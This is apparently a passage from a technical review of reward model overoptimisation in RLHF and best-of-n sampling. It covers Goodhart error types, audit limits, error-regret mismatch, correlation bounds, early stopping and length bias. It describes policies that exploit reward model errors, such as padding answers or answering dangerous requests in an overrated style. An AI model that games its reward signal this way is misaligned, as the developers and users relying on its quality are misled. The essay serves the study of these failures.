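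The normal model supports the first part of this reading. The highest of n standard normal draws averages about 1.3 times d for every n from 2 to 60,000, so a straight line in d is a natural baseline. With normal noise, the gold reward, measured in standard deviations among answers to the same question, should rise by about 1.3ρ per unit of d, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and gold reward. At 80 per cent ranking accuracy, where ρ is 0.81, the predicted slope is about 1.1. A held-out set therefore does predict something like α, but the normal model has no term corresponding to β.

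### How much the fits can establish about causes

When a fitted curve has one straight term and one bent term, every cause of bending contributes to β, whether or not it is extremal. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, simulated best-of-n with a bounded true reward and independent errors. Normal errors never produced a downturn, but errors from four heavy-tailed distributions did by n = 512 at all six levels of correlation they tried. Nothing in these simulations was out of distribution. In another simulation, normal errors that were larger for worse answers made best-of-n perform worse than random choice. Ranking accuracy was 83 per cent in one of these failures.

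Best-of-n can also become more likely to fail as n grows when the reward model's errors are confined to the top of the score range. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) showed this by reversing the ranking among the highest-scoring summaries and leaving all other scores correct.

The phrase "out of distribution" can mislead for best-of-n, because the proxies learned from answers by the same kind of policy that later supplied the candidates. Their 90,000 training pairs contained 180,000 answers, of which about 180 would have been in the top thousandth by score. Answers like the best-of-1000 winners are therefore rare in the training data but not absent. Reinforcement learning can produce new kinds of answers, so the extremal Goodhart explanation fits it better than it fits best-of-n.

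But the reinforcement-learning curve has an infinite slope at the origin, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They tried using ln(1 + d), which makes the slope finite, but it extrapolated substantially worse. α is therefore not an initial slope, and its value depends on the unit of measurement. Expressing the KL divergence in bits instead of nats leaves the curve unchanged, but in the illustrative example it increases the loss attributed to β at the peak from 1.34 to 1.51. When the divergence is below one nat, ln d is negative, so the supposedly extremal β term would add reward. If α reflects noise, it is also odd that the same α fitted proxies whose sizes differed by a factor of 1,000.

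The estimate of regressional error is also less precise than it appears in the table, because it requires a single slope for the proxy, and Gao and colleagues found that a straight line did not fit the proxy rewards well.

Causal error is the hardest to identify from the curves, because Gao et al. expected it to have the same shape as regressional error. Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning could help. Best-of-n is pure selection, which on Manheim and Garrabrant's account cannot produce a causal effect, so the effect could appear only under reinforcement learning. At equal proxy rewards, reinforcement learning had the lower gold reward at first, which is consistent with a causal effect, but it later reached a higher peak gold reward than best-of-n.

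Extremal error is therefore a plausible explanation for β, but the fits do not test it. β declines as proxy size increases, which is consistent with larger proxies generalising better to unusual answers, but also with their errors having thinner tails. Distinguishing between these explanations would require examining the errors themselves.

### What an auditor could have known in advance

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the curve predicted the results well. This advance prediction is the strongest evidence for the formula. It required more than an ordinary audit, because estimating α and β took gold labels on answers that best-of-n had already selected. The extrapolation was also modest in d, which rises by only 30 per cent, from 2.4 to 3.2, when n increases 60-fold.

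Neither an ordinary audit nor a smooth curve can reveal a defect too rare to have affected the data. Gui and colleagues prove more generally that a pool of labelled answers isn't enough to certify that best-of-n will keep improving once n exceeds the size of the pool.

Within that size, a fixed pool can reveal a great deal. Let Q(u) be the average true reward of answers at quantile u of the proxy scores for their question. The average true reward under best-of-n is then

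V(n) = ∫ Q(u) n u^(n−1) du, with u running from 0 to 1.

As n grows, the weight n u^(n−1) concentrates near u = 1. Gui and colleagues prove that V can start to decrease only if Q does. Every candidate comes from the reference policy, so an auditor who labels enough of that policy's highest-scoring answers can predict a best-of-n failure, whether extremal error or heavy-tailed noise causes it. The usual audit misses the failure because it lacks labels for those answers. This result doesn't extend to reinforcement learning, which may change the distribution of answers.

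Gao and colleagues also tested whether validation loss, which is easier to measure, would suffice. It measures how badly a proxy predicts held-out labels, taking the proxy's confidence into account. A proxy that assigns equal probability to both labels has a loss of 0.693. They hypothesised that two proxies with equal validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, regardless of their size and training data. When they compared validation loss with the gold reward of best-of-1000, they found what they called "weak evidence" for this.

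The proxies also improved on both measures together as training data grew. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size stayed close to chance, and optimising against them gave correspondingly poor gold rewards. Repeating the same 2,000 comparisons four times hardly helped, with a loss of 0.684, whereas 8,000 different comparisons lowered the loss to 0.655 and clearly raised the gold reward.

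This suggests that held-out data provide some information about extremal failure, probably because more parameters and more data reduce errors on both ordinary and extreme answers. The proxies compared share an architecture and a source of labels, so the pattern may not hold for proxies built differently. The gold reward at n = 1,000 also combines the effects of α and β, so it doesn't show how far the reward would fall with further optimization.

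### What later experiments confirm and change

The gold reward also rises and then falls with other models. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, trained a 410-million-parameter policy against 70-million-parameter proxies, with a 7-billion-parameter gold reward model. In the first round, the gold reward fell below zero at KL divergences beyond about 200 nats. They then repeated the procedure with fresh gold labels on the current policy's answers. This reduced overoptimisation, as a formula by Gao and colleagues had predicted, but some remained after four rounds. They also warn that similar average proxy and gold rewards can hide differences among the highest-scoring answers.

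Gao and colleagues had found no clean rule for how α and β depend on the amount of training data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one for the height of the peak. They model gold rewards as independent normal variables with standard deviation σ, and prove that M comparisons and a KL divergence of K nats cannot support a gain larger than

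σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given question. The KL budget should therefore be about ln(pM). With 300,000 comparisons and an illustrative p of 1 per cent, that is 8 nats, and ten times as many comparisons would justify only 2.3 nats more.

They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and best-of-n up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √(ln M) explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in peak gold reward and a curve in ln M explained 99.0 per cent, so the data barely distinguish the two. With noise-free labels, the square-root form fitted the two larger proxies significantly better. The theory does not assume that proxies fail in any special way on unusual answers, which suggests that limited data alone may largely determine the height of the peak. The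 theory does not explain why gold reward falls after the peak.

Downturns seem less common when the true reward is whether an answer is correct. Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with known correct answers, having each model choose among up to 32 responses. On the programming task, but none of the others, responses scored in the top eighth were correct less often than average for six of the 13 models. One of the six, Eurus-RM-7B, was most accurate at n = 2 and had lost 5.9 percentage points by n = 32. Three others, including Nemotron-340B, did worse than random choice from the start.

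Ranking accuracy identified the harmful cases almost as well as a measure built from the top scores. An audit using ranking accuracy had a 97.2 per cent chance of ranking a harmful case as riskier than a harmless one, compared with 98.3 per cent for the top-score measure, a difference well within the uncertainty. This agrees with the validation-loss finding, though there were few harmful cases and choosing among 32 responses is not much optimisation.

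*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) provides the clearest evidence on the other side. Generative reward models are language models that write a verdict on two answers instead of computing a score. Raychev and colleagues trained two types to judge short stories. One type reasons before giving its verdict, and the other gives only the verdict. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes served as the gold judge. The reasoning type agreed with the gold judge more often on held-out pairs at every size, but in seven of eight settings, the policies trained with the verdict-only type reached a higher peak under the gold judge.

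The reversal occurred to some extent even within one type. A reasoning model with 79.2 per cent held-out accuracy trained a better policy than a later version with 82.3 per cent. Held-out accuracy may thus help distinguish reward models of very different quality but be a poor guide for choosing between good ones. The types also differed in how they were trained, which weakens the comparison between them. The gold judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, and may have favoured policies trained with reward models whose judgments resembled its own. When a different model judged a small sample, policies trained with verdict-only models won 42 of 80 comparisons, which is consistent with no difference.

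### Limits of a synthetic gold reward

A gold reward model has its own faults, and exploiting them counts as success in an experiment that defines the model as correct. In the riddle example, best-of-30,000 chose an answer about potholes with a gold score of 0.55, above the 0.48 for "A sponge". Raychev and colleagues report that in one of their settings, 94 per cent of the stories from the verdict-only type's best policy began with the same line.

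Gao and colleagues say that one reason their results might not transfer to human judges is that reward models are correlated with each other. Their proxies and their gold model had the same architecture, so the models probably shared some errors, which has the same effect as a bias that annotators share. With human judges, the true reward might peak earlier and fall faster than it does in the gold curves. The noise-free labels also leave out ordinary disagreement among annotators.

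The experiment in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) came closer to real conditions by using GPT-4o instead of a gold reward model to stand in for human judges. According to the paper, nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation had used synthetic rewards. Its 7-billion-parameter reward model reached 82.9 per cent accuracy on a test set. A policy trained against that model with PPO won 50.8 per cent of comparisons with the starting policy after 79 steps, and 46.8 per cent after 158. The decline after a small initial gain resembles the 2022 curves, but human judges might have rated the same answers differently from GPT-4o.

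## How much a small test error guarantees

In the experiments with gold rewards, a lower held-out error often goes with a better policy after optimisation, though not reliably. Theory can answer the narrower question of how bad the policy that maximises the reward model's score can be if developers know only that the model's average error is small on some distribution of answers.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that a sufficiently low expected error guarantees low regret, which is the true reward lost by using the optimised policy instead of the best available one. But they also prove that for any fixed expected error, however small, some realistic data distributions allow large regret. They call low error with high regret an error-regret mismatch.

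### Safe and unsafe data distributions

Developers measure the error on a distribution D of questions and answers. The expected error is the average distance between the reward model's score and the true reward over D, divided by the range of the true reward. Regret runs from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. Fluri and colleagues call D safe for an error ε and a regret L if every policy that maximises a reward model with an expected error of at most ε has regret below L. An infinitely large audit with perfect labels would measure this expected error exactly, so the definition leaves out sampling error.

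The favourable result is easy to derive for a single question. Suppose the policy's answer is worse than the best one by a fraction L of the range. The reward model must then score that answer at least as high as the best one, so its errors on the two answers add up to at least L. The average error over D is therefore at least L times the probability of the rarer of the two. If the measured error is below L times the probability of the rarest answer, a regret of L is impossible. In a forum post summarising the paper, Lukas Fluri gives the general version for tasks with many steps, which depends on the rarest case in the same way and is tight up to a factor of √2.

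For a language model, this guarantee is useless in practice. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁹⁴ twenty-token answers, so the least likely answer has a probability of at most about 10⁻⁹⁴, and the expected error would have to be even smaller for the guarantee to apply.

The unfavourable result holds whenever there is at least one bad policy whose answers are rare under D. If a policy has regret of at least L and its answers together have a probability below ε, a reward model can give those answers the highest possible reward and equal the true reward everywhere else. Its error is at most 1 on the rare answers and zero on the rest, so its expected error is below ε, even though the bad policy maximises its score.

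Fluri gives the example of a chatbot that should refuse dangerous requests. The training data contain many harmful answers with low rewards, but almost none in which a cat emoji replaces every space. A reward model could rate that style highly with almost no increase in training error, and the optimised chatbot could then answer every dangerous request in that style.

Collecting more varied data does not always help. If there are at least 1/ε bad policies and no two of them share any answers, every possible D is unsafe. With an ε of 1 per cent, 100 such styles of harmful answer are enough, because their probabilities under D add up to at most one, so at least one style has a probability of 1 per cent or less. Fluri and colleagues also derive linear inequalities that D satisfies if and only if it is safe, but an auditor cannot use them as a test because their coefficients depend on the true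 reward.

These results are worst-case. D counts as unsafe if even one bad reward model exists, including one that no training procedure would produce. Fluri says that deep learning often does better than the worst case and calls the results weak evidence that current techniques are not ready for high-stakes use. That seems fair, because the results show that low error does not guarantee low regret but do not estimate how often low error comes with high regret.

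### What a penalty for leaving the reference policy changes

Developers rarely maximise the score alone, and Fluri and colleagues extend both results to objectives with a penalty. The optimised policy is sure to beat the reference policy if the error is small enough and the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised true reward. But a mismatch is still possible when a worst-case policy's answers have a probability of at most ε/(1 + C), where C is a finite number that depends on the penalty and the task.

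A small test error gives little protection, as the exact solution for a KL penalty of strength τ shows. Suppose bad answers have a total probability p under the reference policy and all other answers score zero. The bad answers make up half of the optimised policy's output once their score reaches τ × ln((1 − p)/p). This is 9.2τ for p = 1/10,000 and 13.8τ for p = 1/1,000,000. The required overstatement grows only logarithmically as bad answers become rarer, while its contribution to the mean error falls from 0.0009τ to 0.000014τ.

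In RLHF the error is even less visible, because annotators give comparisons rather than scores. An error in the predicted probability of a preference cannot exceed 1, however extreme the score. If p is 1/10,000, at most about 2 in 10,000 comparisons include a bad answer, so the average error in these probabilities is at most 0.0002. Fluri and colleagues prove that data from the reference policy are unsafe for RLHF with a KL penalty if every question has a bad answer that that policy is sufficiently unlikely to give. They expect real language models to meet this condition, because these models concentrate their probability on a tiny fraction of possible answers.

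Kwa and colleagues' favourable result for independent, light-tailed errors also holds with a KL penalty, since weakening the penalty lets the true reward rise without limit. But Fluri and colleagues allow errors that depend on the true reward, including an error that falls exactly on the bad answers.

### A region that the audit misses

A real audit is finite, so it can also miss a rare defect, like the score-raising string of characters in the earlier example. Suppose the reward model overrates 1 in 10,000 of the reference policy's answers by ten points, and ordinary scores have a standard deviation of about one. An audit of 3,000 answers includes none of these overrated answers with probability 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰, or 0.74. Best-of-10,000 sampling draws at least one with probability 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, or 0.63, and an overrated answer will nearly always get the highest score. If such answers are equally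 common for every question, about 63 per cent of the selected answers will be defective.

| Share of answers in the region | Chance that 3,000 audited answers miss it | Chance that best-of-10,000 reaches it | Addition to the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 5% | over 99.9% | 0.01 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 74% | 63% | 0.001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 97% | 10% | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.7% | 1% | 0.00001 |

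An auditor who finds no such error in 3,000 answers can say with 95 per cent confidence only that the region holds fewer than about 1 in 1,000 answers. To show with the same confidence that best-of-10,000 has at most a 1 per cent chance of reaching the region, the auditor would need about three million labelled answers with no such error.

Measuring the mean squared error instead of the mean error helps somewhat, because squaring gives large errors more weight. The region adds 10²/10,000, or 0.01, to the mean squared error, so its root mean square is 0.1. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error among the answers that best-of-n selects is at most n/√(2n − 1) times the root mean square error on the reference policy's answers. For n = 10,000 the factor is 70.7, so the bound is 7.1 points. The average error in the example is 63 per cent of ten, or 6.3 points, so a rare region of this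 kind produces nearly the largest average error possible under best-of-n for a given mean squared error.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, show that no way of choosing answers removes the problem. They compare the chosen answers with those of a better policy. Their coverage coefficient, which measures how well the reference policy covers the better one, is the ratio of an answer's probability under the better policy to its probability under the reference policy, averaged over the better policy's answers. If the better policy gives only the best 1 per cent of the reference policy's answers, in the same relative proportions, the coefficient is 100. Every selection procedure falls short of the better policy in at least one case by at least a quarter of √(coefficient × mean squared error). With a coefficient of 100 and a mean squared error of 0.01, the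 shortfall in that case is at least 0.25.

Huang and colleagues also prove that best-of-n gets worse beyond some value of n, and they propose a procedure that limits how far selection can favour rare answers. On grade-school maths problems with one open reward model, accuracy rose and then fell as n grew under best-of-n, but did not fall under their procedure.

*Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) gives a different bound, which depends on the reward model's largest error instead of its average squared error. This guarantee does not weaken as n grows. But the largest error in the example is ten points whether the region contains one answer in a hundred or one in a billion, and no sample can establish the largest error among answers outside the sample.

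### What a correlation guarantees

An auditor can often estimate the correlation r between a reward model's score and the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) calls a proxy reasonable if r is positive on the outputs of a reference policy. Under its definition, reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for such a proxy has a lower true reward than the reference policy.

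They then prove a lower bound on the true reward, which holds for errors of any shape. Standardise both rewards so that they have mean zero and variance one on the reference policy's answers. Call them Z for the true reward and Y for the proxy, and consider the difference Y − rZ. On the reference policy's answers its mean is zero and its variance is

1 + r² − 2r × r = 1 − r².

Now let w be the ratio between an answer's probability under the new policy and its probability under the reference policy. The average of Y − rZ under the new policy equals the reference average of (w − 1)(Y − rZ). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this is at most the square root of the reference average of (w − 1)² times 1 − r². The average of (w − 1)² is the chi-squared divergence, another measure of how far the new policy has moved. Since the averages of Y and Z under the new policy are the gains in proxy and true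 reward, rearranging gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × chi-squared divergence)) / r,

with both gains in standard deviations. The new policy must not give any answer that the reference policy never gives.

Best-of-n sampling makes an answer at quantile u of the scores n × uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) uses this ratio to derive a chi-squared divergence of (n − 1)²/(2n − 1). This divergence grows roughly as n/2, whereas the KL divergence grows only as the logarithm of n.

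Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, sharpen the bound by finding the worst true reward that has correlation r with the proxy. If g is the proxy gain, the guaranteed true gain is

r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(chi-squared divergence − g²).

The next table gives both bounds for normally distributed scores with r = 0.816, the correlation in the earlier model with normal noise. The last column shows the gain if the true reward and the noise are also normal.

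| n | Proxy gain | Chi-squared divergence | Laidlaw bound on true gain | Sharper bound | True gain if everything is normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 1.29 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 7.26 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 1.44 |
| 64 | 2.34 | 31.25 | −1.08 | −1.02 | 1.91 |

Both bounds reach zero at the same point, after n = 24. Beyond that, a correlation of 0.816 does not guarantee that the selected answers are better than a random one. A positive guarantee would require a correlation of at least 0.989 at n = 1,000 and at least 0.9985 at n = 10,000. The large difference between these bounds and the last column comes entirely from the assumption of normality, and the correlation is not evidence for that assumption.

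An auditor who reports only r might miss the worst case for n = 64. In that case the true reward rises with the score up to about the 94th percentile and then falls steeply, so that answers in the top 1 per cent are more than one standard deviation worse than average. Best-of-64 does worse than no selection, yet the correlation is still 0.816, and ranking accuracy on noise-free labels would be about 96 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in the normal model. But this failure is easy to find, because an audit of 3,000 answers contains about 30 in the top 1 per cent, and labelling those would reveal the fall. An auditor can therefore draw a stronger conclusion from the data than from the correlation alone.

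The bound also requires the true value of r, which an audit can misestimate if it misses a rare region. In the earlier example, an overstatement of ten points in the region lowers r only from 0.816 to 0.814. An overstatement of 100 points lowers it to 0.63, but an audit of 3,000 answers would still have a 74 per cent chance of missing the region and reporting a value close to 0.816.

Laidlaw and colleagues turn the bound into a training method that subtracts from the score a multiple of the square root of the chi-squared divergence. This penalises rare answers much more than a KL penalty does. The earlier policy gives answers with huge errors one time in a thousand, while the reference policy gives them one time in a trillion. Its KL divergence is only about 0.02 nats, but its chi-squared divergence is about a million.

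They tested the method in five environments, including RLHF with a larger reward model as the gold reward. In the RLHF environment, the reference policy had a gold reward of 16.37, and training without a penalty lowered it to 9.16. At their best settings, the KL penalty reached 16.81 and the chi-squared penalty 16.94, a difference smaller than the spread between the KL runs. The chi-squared penalty's advantage may therefore be modest when the KL penalty is well tuned. They had to choose the best settings using the true reward, which developers normally cannot observe.

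The choice of which distribution to penalize matters more in tasks with many steps. In an insulin treatment simulator where the proxy gave too much weight to the cost of insulin, a chi-squared penalty on individual actions gave a true reward of −74,800, slightly worse than the reference policy's −72,600. The same penalty on the combinations of states and actions that the policy reached gave −47,600. Small changes in dosing can add up to very different glucose levels, so an audit of single decisions might miss the harm even if it covered those decisions well. The two penalties are the same for a chatbot that gives one answer to one question.

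### Stopping before the worst case becomes possible

Another response is to accept that the proxy is wrong and stop optimising in time. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) treat a reward function as a vector with one entry for each combination of state and action. They measure the difference between the proxy and the true reward as the angle between the two reward vectors, after removing components that don't affect how policies are ranked. They also represent a policy as a vector, whose entries are how often the policy visits each combination. The policy's expected reward is the dot product of this vector and the reward vector.

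A training step that moves the policy at an angle φ to the proxy is certain to raise the true reward if the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy and φ + θ is below 90 degrees. Under the resulting stopping rule, developers stop training once the proxy gain per unit of distance falls below sin θ times the length of the proxy vector. With θ at 30 degrees, they stop when the proxy rises at less than half its maximum rate.

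A question with three possible answers illustrates the rule. The proxy rewards are 3 for A, 2 for B and 0 for C, while the true rewards are 2, 3 and 0. The policy starts by giving each answer a third of the time, for a true reward of 1.67. Training first moves the policy in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, which shifts probability from C mostly to A until C has none left. The policy then gives A 60 per cent of the time and B 40 per cent, for a true reward of 2.4. After that, the proxy can rise only by replacing B with A, which would lower the true reward to 2. The angle between proxy and true reward is 38 degrees, so the rule requires a proxy gain of at least 1.34 per unit of distance. The gain is 2.16 in the first stretch but only 0.71 in the second, so training stops after the first stretch, with the true reward at 2.4.

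If the developers had believed that the angle was at most 15 degrees, the threshold would have been 0.56 and training would have continued to the worse policy. Karwowski and colleagues acknowledge that if the assumed bound θ is too small, their method may do no better than ordinary optimisation. If θ is too large, the method is safe but stops training too soon and loses reward. In their experiments on small simulated environments, the true reward rose and then fell in 19.3 per cent of cases. Early stopping prevented every such fall, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the environment.

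One suggestion is to estimate θ from expert judgements or from what is known about the learning algorithm and its data. This is difficult for reward models. For a single question, the cosine of θ is the correlation between proxy and true reward over all possible answers, weighted equally, and most of those answers are gibberish that no annotator has judged. A held-out set of the reference policy's answers gives a correlation weighted towards common answers, which can be very different.

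### Errors that policy gradient barely notices

The results so far concern policies that fully maximise a score, or selection that can jump to the highest-scoring candidate. Policy-gradient methods such as PPO instead start from the reference policy and raise the probability of answers in proportion to how often they already occur. Shang and colleagues prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that errors on sufficiently improbable answers therefore have little effect for a limited time.

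Their Proposition 2 compares two training runs from the same starting policy, one on the proxy and one on the true reward. The two rewards differ only on a set of answers whose largest error is Δ. Let B be the length of the longest feature vector and T the training time, which is roughly the learning rate multiplied by the number of updates. If the starting policy gives answers in the set with a probability of at most

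2δ / (Δ × e^(10B²T)),

the two policies never differ by more than δ in total variation up to time T. A total variation of 0.01 means that no event's probability differs by more than one percentage point.

The exponential makes this condition very strict. With B = 1, Δ = 1 and δ = 0.01, the guarantee covers a set with an initial probability of 1 in 10,000 only up to T = 0.53. By comparison, training takes 6.2 units of time to move a policy from 50 to 95 per cent right answers when the choice is between a right answer worth 1 and a wrong one worth −1, each with its own feature. A guarantee over that period would require an initial probability of about 2 in 10²⁹.

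The danger often begins much later than the condition implies. Suppose the region contains 1 in 10,000 answers, each with a proxy reward of 1 and a true reward of 0, and all other answers have a reward of 0 on both. The region's answers share one feature, and each of the many other answers has its own. Under exact policy gradient, the region's share takes about 9,900 units of time to grow from 0.01 to 1 per cent, then only about 110 more to reach 50 per cent. An early check of the policy would find almost nothing, because the share grows slowly while it is small.

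The proof assumes a single question, exact gradients and a linear softmax policy. In such a policy, each answer's log-probability is a weighted sum of fixed features, up to a normalising constant. Shang and colleagues acknowledge these simplifications. In real training, developers estimate gradients from samples. A run that draws a million answers would include about 100 from the region, each with an unusually high score. A neural network can also change its features during training, so rewarding common answers can make a rare kind more likely.

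Proposition 2 is consistent with the theorem of Fluri and colleagues because their theorem concerns the policy that training would reach in the limit. Its guarantee does not cover best-of-n, which needs only one candidate from the region. For policy gradient, the direction of an error matters as well as its size. Shang and colleagues show that an answer with a proxy reward below the initial average generally does not gain probability, so understating the reward of an already bad answer is usually harmless. Mean error and correlation count that mistake as heavily as an equal overstatement that the policy could exploit.

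## Reward models that favour long answers

A reward model can mislead a policy even when it has no defect on rare answers, as in the example of answers that name a source. Answer length is the best-known feature that policies exploit in this way.

*Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Singhal and colleagues, first circulated in 2023, for the finding that learned rewards correlate with length and that policies trained on them become verbose. It also cites a 2022 study of causal confusion by Tien and colleagues, among others, for the underlying problem that many different reward functions fit the same preference data.

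### Two causal structures behind the same data

Let I be how informative an answer is, and suppose that this alone determines its quality, so Q = I. Informative answers tend to be longer, so let the answer's length be L = I + noise. Both I and the noise are normal with mean zero and variance one. A reward model that responds only to length learns the slope Cov(Q, L)/Var(L) = 1/2, so it gives an answer of length L the score L/2.

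This reward model does reasonably well on a held-out set, where the longer of two answers is the better one 75 per cent of the time. The score is also right on average at every length. For example, held-out answers with L = 2 have an average quality of 1.

Now suppose the policy learns to add two units of filler to every answer. The average length rises to 2 and the average predicted quality to 1, but the average true quality stays at 0.

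The held-out set could not have revealed this, because a different causal structure produces exactly the same data. Suppose length varies for unrelated reasons, with variance 2, and longer explanations do improve quality, so that Q = L/2 + other influences with variance 0.5. Quality again has variance 1 and covariance 1 with length, so length and quality are distributed in the held-out set exactly as before. But two extra units of length now raise the true quality to 1.

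| Policy | Average length | Predicted quality | True quality if length only reflects information | True quality if length improves answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Best-of-8, choosing the longest | 2.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| Two units added to every answer | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

To detect the preference for long answers, the auditor has to compare padded answers with unpadded ones. Fresh labels on the trained policy's answers would not necessarily help, because if the auditor compares padded answers only with each other, the filler cancels out and ranking accuracy is still 75 per cent.

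### Why the failure is causal

Regressional error occurs in this example but does not explain the failure. Best-of-8 gives an average quality of 1.01, whereas a perfect scorer would reach 1.42. Noise causes the difference, but the score already accounts for it and so correctly predicts the quality of the selected answers.

The failure isn't extremal in length either, because about 8 per cent of the reference policy's answers have a length of at least 2. It would become partly extremal if training pushed the average length to 10, because annotators have judged no answers that long.

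In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, padding is an intermediary intervention, because length lies on the path from quality to score. But reinforcement learning does not have to pad. With τ = 0.5, the exact solution of the KL-penalized objective raises informativeness and noise by one unit each, which gives an average length of 2 and a quality of 1 with a KL divergence of 1 nat. Padding reaches the same length by raising only the noise, by two units, with a KL divergence of 2 nats. Padding therefore does worse on the training objective, but training may find it first because, unlike adding information, it requires no knowledge.

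In a toy problem, the learning algorithm determined whether an agent manipulated an indicator or waited for it to change. Ashton (2020), in *Causal Campbell-Goodhart's law and Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a dog that wants to walk in sunshine. Air pressure, which the dog cannot observe, determines both the weather and the reading of a barometer. The dog can wait for a high reading (selection) or press a button that sets the reading to high (intervention). DQN, which learns from a store of past experience, pressed the button in all ten training runs and earned an average reward of 2.05. A2C, which learns only from the policy it is currently following, waited in all ten and earned 4.15. Ashton suggests that DQN did worse because its store mixes real high readings with forced ones.

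A2C's success gives developers little reassurance about RLHF. A2C's reward came from the actual weather, so pressing the button led to walks with low reward. In RLHF, the reward is the proxy itself, and padding an answer raises it. PPO, like A2C, learns from its current policy, but nothing in its training signal would discourage padding.

### Comparing best-of-n with reinforcement learning

Developers can also compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning here, as in the gold-reward experiments, provided that the two optimised policies produce answers of the same average length. If the answers from reinforcement learning are then clearly worse, intervention is a plausible explanation.

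An extremal error in a feature other than length could cause the same gap. Training can also damage a policy for reasons unrelated to the reward model, such as a learning rate that is too high. A control run with a different reward would help separate this damage from the effect of the score.

Finding no gap is also weak evidence of safety, because a short run may have acted mostly like selection and a longer one might start to pad answers. Best-of-n can test only a limited range of lengths, because the number of candidates it needs rises quickly. In the length model, it needs 8 candidates per question to reach an average length of 2 and about 250 to reach 4.

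### Controlled edits

An auditor can also use controlled edits, which are pairs of answers that differ in one chosen feature while quality stays the same. To test for length bias, the auditor lengthens an existing answer without adding information and scores both versions. In the length model, adding two units of filler raises the score by 1 for every answer. New quality labels for both versions then distinguish the two causal structures, since quality stays the same in the first and rises by 1 in the second. A few such pairs can identify the right structure, which is impossible with even a million unedited examples. This is still a static audit, even though it includes interventions, because the set is fixed before any optimisation.

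Auditors usually ask a language model to make the edits, and it tends to change other things as well. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) show in *RATE* how this can distort the result. They added spelling mistakes to film reviews that began with a vowel, and left the other reviews alone. They then had GPT-4o rewrite each review to switch its first letter from a vowel to a consonant or the reverse, and it also corrected the spelling without being asked. One review with mistakes had a reward of −7.6 and its rewritten version −5.6, so a direct comparison suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the reward by two points, even though the spelling also changed.

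They fix this by having GPT-4o rewrite the answer a second time to change the first letter back. The auditor then compares the two rewrites, both spelled correctly. In the example both score −5.6, so the estimated effect of the vowel is correctly zero. Averaging these differences over many answers gives the effect of the feature on the reward.

Reber and colleagues prove that the method works if the unintended changes do not depend on the direction of the edit and their effect on the reward simply adds to the effects of everything else. The first condition is doubtful for length. A rewriter can add new examples when it expands an answer but has to leave something out when it shortens one, so the estimated effect of length may include some effect of the information added or removed.

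The direction of the edit also matters because, as Reber and colleagues find, the effect of adding a feature to answers that lack it can differ substantially from the effect of removing it from answers that have it. An auditor worried about padding needs to measure the effect of adding length to short answers.

When applied to several leading reward models, the method showed a much smaller effect of length than a simple comparison of long and short answers had suggested. The paper concludes that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of such comparisons. One of the models was NCSOFT's revision of an earlier model, intended partly to remove length bias, and its improvement was also smaller than it first appeared.

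### What recent reward models reward

In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers twice, as in *RATE*, to make them longer, more structured, more technical, more flattering or vaguer. For each feature, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs of answers. The models they tested, including four reward models, preferred the longer version 60.1 per cent of the time and the more structured version 89.5 per cent of the time.

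The larger figure is less worrying because people also liked the structured versions, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15 per cent of those pairs. They disagreed on more than 50 per cent of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. A reward model's preference for the edited version is therefore not by itself evidence of bias.

The training data partly explain this. In a sample of 2,500 training comparisons, annotators chose the structured answer 65.5 per cent of the time when only one of the two was structured. The figure for jargon was 54.4 per cent. The reward models seem to have greatly amplified a slight tendency in the labels.

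Some newer reward models have the opposite length bias. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) collected a correct answer (171 words on average) and an incorrect one (184 words) to each of a set of school maths problems. They then had a language model expand the correct answers to an average of 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer equally often in both versions. An older model based on DeBERTa performed at chance when the correct answer was short but usually preferred it when it was long. Several recent models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, chose the correct answer less often when it was long.

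Fein and colleagues count Skywork-Llama-8B, one of these recent models, among those that penalise verbosity. Yet its scores on RewardBench 2, a public set of labelled comparisons, had a rank correlation of 0.27 with length, which could mislead an auditor into expecting the model to encourage long answers. The correlation may be positive simply because longer answers in the benchmark are better.

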